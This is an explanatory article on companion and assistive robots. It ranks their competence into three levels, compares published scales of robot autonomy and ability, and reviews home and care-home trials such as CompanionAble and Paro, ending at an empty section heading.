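# Levels of competence and autonomy in assistive companion robots

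## Companion robots and three sources of competence

A companion robot is meant to keep a person company over a long time, with or without practical help. An assistive robot helps a person do what age, illness or disability makes hard. Both kinds already work in homes, hospitals and nursing homes, often with older people, and they vary widely in what they can do and how they acquired their abilities. Some leave the factory with every ability they will ever have, while others keep learning from the people they live with. Engineers and philosophers have also discussed robots that would act because of how their actions affect the user's welfare, meaning how well the user's life goes for the user.

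Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, is almost solely a companion robot and does not fetch objects. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed it, and *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) describes its purpose as making people feel emotionally attached to it. Care-O-bot 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, is an assistive robot. Researchers on the European project ACCOMPANY used it to study ways to help older people who want to keep living at home. Heriot-Watt University's *Robot Companions as Home Assistants and Therapeutic Tools*, the abstract of a talk on this research, mentions fetch-and-carry tasks and the use of a robot as a "cognitive prosthetic", an aid to a weakening memory.

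A socially assistive robot helps through talk, encouragement and company, while the user does the physical work. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić defined the term in 2005. Such a robot is designed to help its user reach a goal, such as finishing a course of exercises after a stroke, and researchers judge it by the user's progress. One example is KASPAR, a child-sized humanoid from the University of Hertfordshire, which encourages autistic children to practise social skills.

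One machine can fit all of these descriptions. Hyodol, a soft doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old Korean grandchild, keeps older people company, reminds them to take their medicine and lets their guardians follow their movements. About 10,000 are in the homes of older South Koreans who live alone. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) classes such a machine as a companion because of its purpose, and notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software. The same robot can also change roles. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites a comparison in people's homes between a robot acting as a companion and a robot acting as a coach that led psychological exercises. People preferred the companion, although the paper's own view is that a robot can improve wellbeing without being one.

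### Competence and autonomy

A buyer cannot tell from any of these labels how good the robot is. That depends on its competence, which is what it can do reliably in a stated range of conditions. Autonomy is a separate property, the extent to which the robot senses, decides and acts without human direction. People easily confuse the two because a machine that works alone looks clever.

Robots in therapy research often appear highly skilled but have almost no autonomy. In typical studies, according to the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), a human operator controls the robot remotely without the patient's knowledge, a technique called Wizard of Oz. The robot can speak at the right moment and respond sensibly to the patient because the operator chooses its actions.

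Much of the skill here belongs to the operator, who supplies the judgement while the robot provides a voice and a body. We can therefore learn little from the performance about how the robot would do without an operator. The workshop's organisers considered the technique unsustainable in the long term and wanted robots to take over part of the work under a therapist's supervision. They did not want full autonomy, because the robot's way of choosing actions would be imperfect and, in some kinds of therapy, every action has to suit the patient's state and the goals of the treatment.

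The opposite case comes from a home in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up a sleeping woman's hair. Robohub's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* notes that a cleaner able to tell a sleeping human from an object would have prevented the accident. The machine had plenty of autonomy, but its competence covered dust and furniture and did not extend to a person asleep in its path.

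Both properties matter to Ruth, an invented user who is 82, lives alone and takes a heart tablet at 8 a.m. Her robot fetches things and gives her reminders. If a nurse controlled the robot remotely, it could bring the tablet on time every day with very little competence of its own. If the robot worked alone but could not tell the heart tablets from the sleeping pills next to them, its autonomy would endanger her.

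### The Oxford forum and Sloman's argument

How much a companion must be able to do was already in dispute on 26 October 2007, when computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers met at the University of Oxford for a forum on "artificial companions". Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, organised it in association with COMPANIONS, a European Commission project that he led. The forum's term was broader than "companion robot" and covered any agent, in software or in a physical body, that stays with its owner for long periods and learns the owner's preferences, habits and wishes. In discussion, participants extended the term to vacuum cleaners and car navigation systems.

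COMPANIONS was building software. Its Senior Companion was to keep lonely older people company and help them find information, and its Health and Fitness Companion was to record what its user ate and how much they exercised. In *Introducing artificial Companions*, an introductory chapter of the book that followed in 2010, Wilks says he wants to discuss software entities, not robots. A lecture he gave at Gresham College (2018) shows the kind of task he had in mind, which was helping a person put the events of their whole life, in text or pictures, into one coherent order. This task requires memory and language but no robotic arm.

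The forum's participants disagreed about what a companion robot should be for. Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to technology, worried about relationships based on deceit, in which an object persuades its owner that it knows and cares about them. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, sees a machine's goals as simply the ones people give it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the chapter that grew out of her forum paper, she writes that the potential of robotics lies in extending people's own abilities. Will Lowe of the University of Nottingham was more willing to let a companion push back, and imagined it as an "enforcer" that makes sure its owner finishes a course of antibiotics. But he warned that a well-meaning companion could make its owner's life poorer if it always put the long term first or worked from a rigid or outdated picture of the person.

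Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, was concerned with competence. He told the forum that the detailed requirements for companions were "not at all obvious" and would make the design task very difficult in ways that nobody had noticed. The book version of his paper carries the subtitle "It's harder than you think". Sloman, in *Requirements for Artificial Companions* (2010), argues as follows:

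1. Some of the people whom companions are supposed to benefit will need advice about physical matters: what actions to perform, what devices to acquire, and how to use them.
2. Giving such advice takes the competences that a helpful domestic robot would need. These include vision, an ontology (a stock of categories for the things and events in a home), ways of representing them, and the ability to reason, plan and solve problems.
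3. A companion that only talks, through a screen, a camera and a microphone, will therefore need the same competences in some circumstances.
4. Many of the problems involved are beyond the current state of the art in AI.
5. Anyone who wants a companion that meets plausible requirements "without arbitrary restrictions" therefore has to solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

If Ruth's robot had no arm and her tablet rolled under the cooker, she could still ask it what to do. A useful answer would depend on how far the tablet had gone, whether the handle of a wooden spoon would reach it, whether she could safely kneel on the kitchen floor, and whether she would do better to take another tablet from the box. A companion that only talks therefore has to work out nearly everything that a fetching robot would, although it does not have to do the reaching.

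Some restrictions are sensible. A device that only reminds people to take their tablets is useful, and few would call its narrowness arbitrary. Conversations are harder to restrict because people change the subject. In *Artificial Conversational Companions*, a 2012 requirements analysis, Danilava, Busemann and Schommer found that each prototype they examined kept to a single topic, with no guarantee that the user would do the same. A prototype could also respond poorly within its topic. In one demonstration, a user told a companion built to talk about the working day that traffic had made him late. The program offered sympathy and asked what happened next. They suggest it would have been better to ask whether he still got to his meeting on time, which requires an inference from his plans and the delay. They also criticized requirements such as "be helpful" and "to know its owner" as too vague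 to build from.

The premise that physical advice requires a domestic robot's understanding holds only for advice fitted to a situation that the designers did not foresee, like the tablet under the cooker. The leaflet in a box of tablets contains physical advice, and no understanding is needed to deliver it. A fetching robot also needs more than understanding. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a proposal for pet-like robots, still describes reliable precision manipulation as a challenge for robots that learn, so Ruth's real robot, the one with the arm, has to meet a harder standard than Sloman's argument sets for an adviser.

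His claim about the state of the art has aged more than the rest. In 2007 he described understanding the shapes, processes and causes in an ordinary house as "far beyond the state of the art". Current AI models can take a photograph of a kitchen floor and suggest a way to reach the tablet. Their competence depends on whether they do this reliably enough, in a stated range of conditions, for an 82-year-old to act on the suggestion, and only tests in those conditions can show that.

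### The three levels

Sloman sets a standard for how much competence a companion needs but leaves open where that competence comes from. A robot's policy is the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Programmers can write a policy by hand, such as a rule to announce at 8 a.m. that it is time for the tablet. They can also train a network by giving it many examples of a task, such as recordings of a hand grasping a cup, or by letting it try the task and scoring the results. In both cases, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its actions are right often enough. Deployment begins after delivery, when the robot starts work in Ruth's kitchen, where the cupboards, lighting and habits may differ from anything in its training.

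Companion and assistive robots can then be ranked on three levels. Levels 1 and 2 concern how the robot acquires its skill, and level 3 concerns the aim it uses that skill for. Below, x is all the robot's input at a given moment, including its clock and settings; a is the action it performs; π is its policy; and t is the number of moments since delivery.

- Level 1, fixed competence: everything the robot can do was programmed or trained before delivery and does not change in use. The policy at every later moment is the one it arrived with, so aₜ = π₀(xₜ).
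- Level 2, learning on the job: the robot changes or adds to what it can do through use, teaching or feedback after delivery. An update rule U produces each new policy from the old one and the data d gathered in use, so πₜ₊₁ = U(πₜ, dₜ).
- Level 3, acting from concern: the robot chooses what to do by how it affects the user's welfare, including when nobody has asked. Of the actions open to it, it takes the one with the highest value of E[W | xₜ, a], the welfare W that it expects for the user if it does a in the situation xₜ.

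The ranking orders distinctions that the literature draws separately. It is not an established standard, and published scales of robot autonomy and ability sort machines by other properties. The ideas behind it had already appeared together in the list of desirable features that Peltu and Wilks compiled from the Oxford forum. The list includes predictable behaviour, knowledge of the owner's needs and memories, and a manner that is polite but "firm if that is in the owner's interest". These features conflict. A robot that keeps learning about Ruth will be harder to predict than one that never changes, and being firm in her interest can mean going against her instructions.

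A robot with fixed competence gives Ruth the same reminder in its third year as on its first morning, which may be all she needs. *Rise of the humanbot* (2017), which maps kinds of relationship between humans and robots, notes that robots can support older or impaired people without any capacity to learn. But if Ruth moves her tablets to a cupboard the robot cannot search, it will fail to find them every day until someone reprograms it. If the robot could learn on the job, she could show it the cupboard once. Learning can also make a robot worse, or at least make it seem worse. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people who had repeated sessions with a learning robot rated it less competent by the last session when it used one of the three update methods tested.

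These two levels are easy to confuse because a fixed policy can look like a learning one. Furby, an owl-like toy on the forum's list of examples, starts out speaking its own language and uses more English the longer its owner plays with it. If the makers stored the English words in advance and a counter releases them, the count is just another input to a fixed policy, and the toy belongs at level 1. Likewise, when Ruth's daughter moves the reminder from 8 a.m. to 8:30, she changes a setting without giving the robot any new ability.

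Acting from concern is visible when Ruth has given no order. Suppose it is 8:20 and her tablet is still in its box. The level 3 robot compares how much good it would do her to speak to her, bring the tablet with a glass of water, telephone her daughter or wait. A level 1 robot might also telephone the daughter at 8:20 if a programmer had written that rule, but it would do so whether or not the call helped Ruth. The level 3 robot has to rely on an estimate, because no sensor measures welfare, and Ruth's welfare can differ from what she orders or wants at the moment, for instance when she announces that she is skipping the tablet today. Whether a robot that makes such estimates thereby cares about her depends partly on where its motives come from.

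Level 3 concerns the robot's aim, so it is compatible with either way of acquiring skill. The robot's estimate of what is good for Ruth might stay as it was at delivery or improve as the robot gets to know her. It could pursue her welfare with an arm that never learns a new grasp. Another robot could keep learning for years while aiming only to carry out orders. The aim also does not supply skill. A vacuum cleaner that chose every movement for its owner's welfare would still have sucked in the sleeping woman's hair if it could not detect her.

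## Published scales and what each one ranks

Engineers, psychologists and standards bodies have published many scales of robot autonomy and ability. Most rank robots by how much of the work a person still does while the robot is running, or by how much the robot can do. A smaller group deals with learning, or with what the robot knows about its user. Hardly any rank robots by where their skill comes from. The scales use the same numbers for different things, so "level 4" means little to a buyer who doesn't know which scale the seller is using.

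### Who controls the robot

The ancestor of the control scales comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators at a distance control such vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, to search for objects under water and recover them. They set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer:

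1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
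7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and also whether to tell the person.

At step 5, Ruth's robot offers to fetch her heart tablet at 8 a.m. and waits for her to say yes. At step 6, it says it is about to fetch the tablet and goes unless she stops it. At steps 7 to 9, the robot does the same work, and the steps differ only in what Ruth hears about it afterwards. The list does not rank how well the computer chooses.

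Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted the idea to robots. They split a task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do and acting, and they looked at whether the human, the robot or both do each part. Their scale has ten points:

1. Manual: the human does all the sensing, planning and acting.
2. Tele-operation: the human senses and plans, and the robot helps to carry out the action, for instance by gripping an object.
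3. Assisted tele-operation: the human steers, but the robot steps in when it senses a problem, such as an obstacle ahead.
4. Batch processing: the human sets the goals and plans, and the robot carries them out.
5. Decision support: human and robot both produce plans, the human chooses one, and the robot carries it out.
6. Shared control with human initiative: the robot does the task while the human watches and can step in with new goals or plans.
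7. Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the task and asks the human for help when it gets into difficulty.
8. Executive control: the human gives a general goal, and the robot does the rest.
9. Supervisory control: the robot does everything while the human monitors it continuously and can override it.
10. Full autonomy: the robot does everything without human intervention.

To place a robot on this scale, a designer first names the task and considers how critical it is, who would answer for a mistake and how complicated the surroundings are. The designer then decides which parts of the task the robot should do, and to what extent, which determines the robot's level on the scale. The last step is to study how this level affects the people who work with the robot, including whether they accept it and still know what is going on.

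Because the procedure starts from a task, one robot can work at several points in a single morning. When Ruth's robot reads its clock and speaks the reminder, it works at point 10. If she asks it to bring the tablets and it finds its own way to the cupboard, it works at point 8. If it cannot find the box and asks her where she put it, it moves to point 7.

A designer can also let the user choose the level of autonomy. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a 2026 system in which people direct robots in a kitchen with an eye tracker and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At level 1, users steer the robot and select objects with their eyes, and give each action command through EEG. At level 2, they select a landmark and the robot drives there by itself, but they still choose the objects and give high-level commands. At level 3, they choose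 something to eat or drink, and the robot navigates and handles the objects. The robot is the same at every level, so the levels are closer to settings than to grades of robot.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, uses four grades (low, assistant, task-based and high) based on who has the authority to decide. It also recommends describing four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A single grade would not show, for example, that a robot can drive itself along every hospital corridor but needs a nurse's approval before handing over a drug. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 systematic review, also examines individual functions rather than the whole robot,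 reporting which kinds of sensing and acting researchers usually automate.

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reject the assumption, built into most control scales, that whatever control the human gives up passes to the robot. An operator can be busy directing a swarm of drones while the drones are busy pursuing their own part of the goal. A robot can also wander with no operator and no goal, in which case neither the human nor the robot is in charge of where it goes.

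Kim and colleagues reached this view after reviewing 500 research papers that mention autonomy. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 defined autonomy or implied a definition, and in 178 of these it meant the absence of a human operator. This narrow meaning may explain some seemingly conflicting results. One study found that people trust a robot more when it has more autonomy, while another found that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the researchers measured different properties, with one study measuring human intervention and the other the robot's cognitive abilities.

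They therefore separate six forms of autonomy:

- Operational autonomy is the extent to which the robot runs without a human operator. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans its assigned area alone has a great deal, and a robot in a Wizard of Oz study has little or none.
- Intentional autonomy is the extent to which the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally. The wandering robot has none.
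- Shared autonomy is the extent to which operator and robot both pursue goals while the robot runs, either at the same time or by taking turns.
- Non-deterministic autonomy is the extent to which designers leave the robot's behaviour unspecified before it starts. A robot with the instructions "forward one metre, turn left" has little, and one that receives a destination and works out the route has more.
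- Cognitive autonomy covers making decisions, understanding other people's states of mind, learning from experience and reasoning about right and wrong.
- Physical autonomy covers freedom of movement and independence from a charger.

A robot can have much of one form of autonomy and little of another, so the forms are not successive steps. Non-deterministic autonomy does not require learning on the job. A robot that plans its own routes takes a different path through every house, even if its planning program never changes after delivery. Its competence is then fixed, but its behaviour is still hard to describe in advance. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody has a clear way to measure non-deterministic autonomy, since the robot's program still determines what it does in any given situation.

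### How able the robot is

The Society of Automotive Engineers has a well-known control scale with six levels of driving automation, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does. Designers of humanoid scales borrowed this pattern to grade what a robot can do, so scales of ability look like scales of control even when they don't include a human operator.

China's grading of humanoid robots has this ancestry. The China Institute of Electronics issued it in May 2025, and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the work. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes a framework that combines the grading logic of self-driving cars and industrial robots. It assesses four abilities:

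- perception and cognition (P), which includes understanding the surroundings and the robot's own state;
- decision-making and learning (D), which includes planning tasks and adjusting decisions as conditions change;
- execution and performance (E), which includes balance, navigation and control of the joints and hands;
- collaboration and interaction (C), which covers communication and joint work with people and other machines.

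The scale grades robots from L1 to L5 in order of increasing intelligence. It has 22 primary indicators, a general safety baseline and a guide that matches grades to typical uses. It is intended for fields including health care for older people.

The government's own framework followed in 2026 and is much wider. TechNode reports that the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System covers the robots' full lifecycle and the whole industry that makes them. It provides for standards on core technologies, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. A robot could earn a high intelligence grade for balance and planning before anyone had decided what it may do in a bedroom, so such a system has to cover more than intelligence grades.

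The German engineering institute Fraunhofer IPA built a scale for companies considering buying humanoids. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's abilities into four domains: mobility and locomotion, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security. It lists 18 capabilities within these domains, including path planning, force perception, task planning and learning, and grades each from 0 to 4. Level 0 means the robot lacks the capability or has only a rigid version that cannot cope with variation. Flexibility, stability and autonomy increase through Levels 1 to 3. Level 4 is a "technically visionary" standard at which the robot works reliably in unknown and disturbed conditions, at least as well as a human.

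The grades matter only in relation to a task. An assessor works out the minimum level the task needs for each capability, then gives each domain the highest level that any of its capabilities needs. Loading and unloading trucks needs level 3 for mobility and level 4 for manipulation, cognition and safety, because the boxes shift, the loads are heavy and people work close by. Tending a machine needs only level 2 in all four domains. Picking orders in a warehouse needs level 3 for mobility and safety but level 2 for manipulation and cognition.

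Jordan and colleagues then used the method to assess a commercially available robot, the G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, which is famous for walking and acrobatics. It comes with controllers for walking and balance, and its owner can trigger some basic arm movements, but the buyer has to program any useful application. A G1 bought for Ruth could walk to the cupboard but would need programming to do anything useful there. Few uses have appeared beyond dancing shows and boxing competitions. Fraunhofer HNFIZ, the group of research centres in Heilbronn where the institute developed the scale, concludes that the robot shows considerable progress in areas such as mobility but needs significant development before it can fully meet industrial requirements.

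The Navigator's designers expect it to transfer quickly to households. The scale itself may well do so, but the requirements would need reworking for a setting like Ruth's kitchen, which has none of the arrangements in their truck example. There, the packages stay closed, human workers open the truck, and a person with lifting equipment handles items too awkward to carry.

Two research surveys from 2025 grade robots as wholes instead of ability by ability. *Toward Embodied AGI*, by Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun, describes five stages toward embodied general intelligence, meaning a robot that could do almost any physical task a person might give it. The stages are single tasks (L1), combinations of tasks (L2), general-purpose work under limited conditions (L3), highly general-purpose robots (L4) and all-purpose robots (L5). The scale ranks robots by the breadth of what they can do. A robot that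 can only vacuum remains at L1 even if it vacuums perfectly, while one that can vacuum and clear the table when its owner says "tidy up" has started on L2, even if it makes occasional mistakes.

In *Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models*, Xiaoxiao Long and colleagues grade intelligent robots from IR-L0 to IR-L4. The grades are, in order, basic execution, programmed response, elementary perception and adaptation, human-like cognition and collaboration, and full autonomy. The scale mixes control with ability, since it combines independence from people with task difficulty, adaptation to surroundings and social understanding. A single label is convenient, but a robot that understands people well and needs constant supervision has no obvious place on the scale.

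### Learning and knowledge of the user

The ability scales include learning, but not always learning after delivery. China's grading groups learning with decision-making and mentions large models, reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) and imitation learning as methods. A manufacturer can use all three before the robot leaves the factory, so a robot could get a high grade in this category even if its policy never changes after that.

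The Navigator lists learning as one of five capabilities in its cognition domain. Jordan and colleagues define it as the capability to improve or adapt behaviour from experience, feedback, demonstration or process knowledge, without manual reprogramming. For example, a robot has learned in this sense if its user shows it the new cupboard where she keeps her tablets and it finds them there the next morning. However, a robot can score well on perception and task planning without being able to learn.

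In *From Screens to Scenes*, a survey of embodied AI (AI with a physical body) in healthcare, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) arrange these systems in five levels of intelligence and grade learning in a separate column. They care about learning because development of most current AI ends before use begins, which they see as a barrier to adapting to real clinics, where needs and surroundings keep changing. They also find that most companion robots are reactive, responding to what a person does but seldom anticipating what the person will need.

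*User-Adaptive Interaction in Social Robots* (Gonçalo Martins, Luís Santos and Jorge Dias, 2019) sorts robots that adapt to people into three classes according to their user model, the stored picture of a person's abilities, habits and preferences. Some have no user model and react only to what they sense at the moment, for instance by speaking louder when the room is noisy. Others have a static model, such as a note entered at delivery that Ruth is hard of hearing in her left ear. The rest keep updating their model as they interact with the person.

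A static user model corresponds to fixed competence, since the robot's knowledge of Ruth stays as her daughter typed it in. An updated model usually brings learning on the job, but only if the updates change what the robot can do. A robot that logged the time of every breakfast but never used the log would hold more information about Ruth without gaining any ability. A robot can also learn without updating its user model, as when it gets better at gripping Ruth's slippery glass and could grip a stranger's just as well.

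### Two home robots on four scales

A simple robotic cat and an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner show how far the scales can disagree. Suppose the cat purrs and rolls over when someone strokes it, follows factory-set rules and stores nothing about its owner. The vacuum cleaner maps the home, cleans whichever room its owner selects, avoids chairs and returns to its charger. The placements below follow from the scales' definitions, though Kim and colleagues discuss the robot vacuum's operational autonomy themselves.

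| Scale | Robotic cat | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues: who senses, plans and acts | 10, full autonomy | 8, executive control, when its owner selects a room |
| Kim and colleagues: forms of autonomy | High operational autonomy; little or none of the other forms | High operational and intentional autonomy; some non-deterministic, cognitive and physical autonomy |
| Jordan and colleagues: level of each capability | 0 for path planning and for grasping | Between 1 and 3 for path planning; 0 for grasping |
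| Martins and colleagues: user model | None | None |

On the scale of Beer and colleagues, the toy cat scores higher than the robot vacuum cleaner. The cat gets the top mark of 10 because no human operator guides it. The vacuum cleaner gets 8 because its owner tells it where to clean, although following orders is most of what people want from a vacuum cleaner. Beer and colleagues define autonomy as sensing, planning and acting towards a goal, so a strict assessor might leave the cat off the scale because it neither plans nor pursues a goal. That would be more sensible than giving it a 10, but the scale would then be unable to grade one of the simplest companion robots on the market.

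Kim and colleagues' taxonomy deals with this better because it treats having no operator and having no goal as separate properties. The cat resembles their wandering robot, which nobody steers and which has no destination. However, the taxonomy does not rank robots overall, so a buyer comparing two machines' autonomy has to specify which form of autonomy they mean.

The cat does its job on a lap and doesn't need to plan a path or grasp anything, so under Jordan and colleagues' own method the required level for both would be 0. Its zeros on the Navigator therefore don't indicate failure. The larger gap is that none of the 18 capabilities covers being good company. The closest, human-robot coordination, is about reading people's intentions in order to work alongside them.

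The user-model classes group the robot vacuum cleaner with the robot cat because neither stores anything about a person. The vacuum cleaner does store a map, which makes it a borderline case of learning during use. Its mapping program never changes, but after a week it can drive straight to the kitchen, which it could not do when new. An assessor who counts the map as a new ability would rank the vacuum cleaner above the cat by source of competence, while one who treats the map as an input to a fixed policy would leave both at level 1.

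If the maker of the robot vacuum that sucked up a sleeping woman's hair had added a reliable way to recognise a person on the floor, the vacuum's place on Beer and colleagues' scale would not have changed, because the owner and robot would still have divided the work in the same way. Its Navigator grades for perception and human-centred safety could have risen. For a family choosing a robot for someone like Ruth, those grades are more useful than the number that measures independence.

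### Where concern for the user might fit

Neither of the ten-step control scales measures the aim behind a robot's actions. At Sheridan and Verplank's step 10, the computer decides whether a job should be done, and its rank is the same whether it bases that decision on Ruth's welfare, its maker's sales figures or a coin toss.

Kim and colleagues come closer with moral autonomy, the part of cognitive autonomy that they define as the capability to use moral reasoning to select actions. They distinguish it from behaviour that merely has moral consequences, and their example, a machine programmed in advance to encourage a patient to take medication, could be Ruth's robot. But a robot could reason morally without acting from concern for Ruth. It could reason from a rule against lying without estimating what is good for her, or weigh her interests against those of her daughter and her neighbours.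 The taxonomy also covers the ability to disregard human commands, which a robot acting for someone's welfare might sometimes need, but only one of the 500 papers used it.

The Navigator's human-centred safety is narrower and grades how well a robot prevents harm during interaction, such as from collisions, excessive force or an object dropped in an emergency stop. At higher levels, the robot anticipates these hazards. A robot could reach the top grade and still do nothing about the tablet Ruth had forgotten, because the robot does not cause that harm.

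Long and colleagues include something like concern in their top level, IR-L4, which they describe as having empathy and ethical reasoning along with full autonomy and long-term learning. This makes concern seem to come only with advanced general ability, so that a modest robot could not have it. Yet level 3 is about the robot's aim, and a robot can pursue an aim with any set of skills.

Liu and colleagues distinguish reactive robots from proactive ones. This distinction is also relevant to concern, because a robot that acts for Ruth's welfare must sometimes act before she asks. However, a robot can be proactive without concern, for example by following a fixed rule to telephone her daughter at 8:20.

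## Fixed competence: robots that do only what they were trained to do

A rule to telephone Ruth's daughter at 8:20 is fixed competence in its simplest form. A programmer wrote it before delivery, and nothing that happens in Ruth's kitchen will change it. Far more capable robots are fixed in the same sense. They get their abilities in three main ways:

- Scripted behaviour links each event that the designers foresaw to a response. At 8 a.m. the robot announces the tablet, and when Ruth presses a button it stops.
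- Hand-built planning works over a fixed set of skills. Programmers supply skills such as driving to a place, opening a door and gripping a box, and record what each skill needs beforehand and what it achieves. A planning program then searches for a chain of skills that leads from the present situation to the goal. Nobody has to write the sequence "drive to the cupboard, open it, grip the box, drive to Ruth" in advance, but the robot cannot add a skill to the set.
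- A large trained network with frozen weights has no list of situations. Its weights are the internal numbers that training adjusted, and "frozen" means that they stay as they were at delivery. The network produces some movement for anything its cameras show, including scenes unlike any in its training.

Many robots combine these. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's planning model for robots. The model is a trained network, but it acts through tools that a developer declares, such as navigation programs and models that move an arm. If none of these tools can open a childproof cap, the robot can't open one, however good the model's plan is.

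### Scripted robots with older people

SERA, a European research project, put a scripted robot rabbit called Nabaztag into older people's homes for about ten days each. The participants were trying to stay active and made weekly exercise plans. The rabbit spoke to them, and they answered mainly by holding up cards with radio tags. Its only information was the time, the day's exercise plan and whether someone was in front of it. The project collected more than 300 videos of these interactions.

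In one exchange, a woman wants to log an hour's walk with her dog, so she shows the robot rabbit the card for 60 minutes. The rabbit has just asked how she is, and its script doesn't accept that card at that point. It asks her to bring up her exercise again after the weather. She shows the card a second time, but the rabbit gives her the forecast and asks whether she will weigh herself. She cannot work out how to tell it no. It says goodbye while she is still trying to log the walk. When it then offers to add something to her log, it fails to read the card, apologises and asks her to try again. She walks out, complaining about a weather report she didn't want, and the rabbit repeats its request after she has gone.

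Midway through, the two briefly seem to be having a conversation. The rabbit starts a sentence about adding exercise to her log, she answers that she did an hour with the dog, and the rabbit continues as if replying, though it would have continued the same way whatever she said.

The project's engineers concluded that the rabbit had to detect whether the user was paying attention, allow interruptions and accept corrections. None of this requires the robot to learn while in use. In their revised design, several small programs run at the same time. One follows the conversation about the weather, another tracks whether anyone is there, and the conversation can start only when both allow it. The user can also drop a topic at any point, so the designers don't have to predict when she will lose patience. The engineers tried this design in simulation. It still depends on the rabbit correctly recognising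 what the user has done, which was part of the original problem.

A larger robot, with wheels and a touch screen, was better received. In *Realization and User Evaluation of a Companion Robot*, Schroeter, Mueller and colleagues report on CompanionAble, a European project for people with mild cognitive impairment. The robot navigated the home on its own, while hand-built dialogues determined what it said and offered. When a reminder was due, it searched for the user and repeated the reminder until they confirmed it. When they were about to go out, it reminded them of any keys or glasses still in its trays.

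Eleven people tried the robot in the spring of 2012: five people with memory impairments, each with a wife or daughter who cared for them, and one man with Alzheimer's disease who came alone. Each session lasted two days in a test home, and the participants slept in their own beds. They all described it as enjoyable, and they most valued the robot's initiative in coming to find them. The carers rated its usefulness very highly. But the robot understood spoken commands so poorly that the researchers switched speech recognition off for the second day of every session. It also sometimes drove past the person it was looking for or stopped where there was no one.

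The participants were forgiving when the robot missed commands, and one remarked that it was not in the mood. Enjoyment is therefore a poor measure of competence, since a user who blames a missed command on mood may never report a fault. The trial also had no control group, and most participants were at ease with computers. It gives good reason to think that people with memory problems will accept reminders from a robot for two days. Finding out whether they would take their pills more reliably over a year would require a longer trial with a comparison group, which Schroeter and colleagues recommend.

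Wendy Moyle of Griffith University led a trial of Paro, the robot seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, published in 2017. Her team randomly assigned the homes to three groups. Residents in one group had Paro for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks, those in another had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Comparing the two seal groups let the researchers separate the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effect of its soft fur and appealing face.

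Residents looked at and talked to the working Paro seal more than the switched-off one. Compared with usual care, the working seal also increased pleasure and reduced agitation observed on video, although a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood or agitation. Much of Paro's benefit may therefore come from being pleasant to hold, with the robotics mainly adding engagement. Such trials cannot settle whether a seal that seems to enjoy being stroked deceives the person stroking it.

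Paro only partly fits this level because it also learns a little during use. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, built it to learn names and to favour actions that people respond to well. Its movements and cries are set at the factory, but feedback changes how it uses them. The Australian trial had no group with the learning turned off, so it cannot show what the learning contributes.

### Memory and skill

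CompanionAble's robot stored new appointments every day, but this did not teach it new skills. A stored fact affects which of its existing abilities a robot uses and when, whereas a new skill extends what it can do. A carer could type a suggestion into the robot's agenda, such as asking whether the user had read the newspaper, and the robot would deliver it with the same routine for finding and addressing the user that it had on its first day.

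The formula for a fixed policy, aₜ = π₀(xₜ), can also describe almost any learning robot, because the input x includes whatever the robot has stored. An engineer could call such a robot a fixed program with a growing memory. A more practical test of whether an ability is fixed is whether the maker could have checked it before delivery by filling the memory with invented entries. Testers can enter a thousand fictitious appointments, including two at the same minute and one on 29 February, and see whether the reminders come. They can also test the robot's method of learning, but not the grip it will work out next year on Ruth's slippery glass, because that grip does not exist yet.

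By this test, a robot vacuum cleaner's map is a stored fact, because testers can load the floor plans of invented homes. If Ruth shows her robot which cupboard now holds her tablets, and it can already open doors of that kind, it stores a location. If the door has a catch the robot could never work before, and it can work the catch after watching her, it has gained a skill. This is true even if the robot only saved a recording of her demonstration and its network's weights did not change, because the definition of level 2 depends on what the robot can do, regardless of where the change is stored.

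Outdated information in a robot's memory can still do harm. A robot whose reminder routine works perfectly will announce the wrong dose every morning if nobody updates the entry after the doctor changes the dose. One wife in the CompanionAble trial said she had to set up the system herself because no one knew her husband better than she did.

### From camera image to movement

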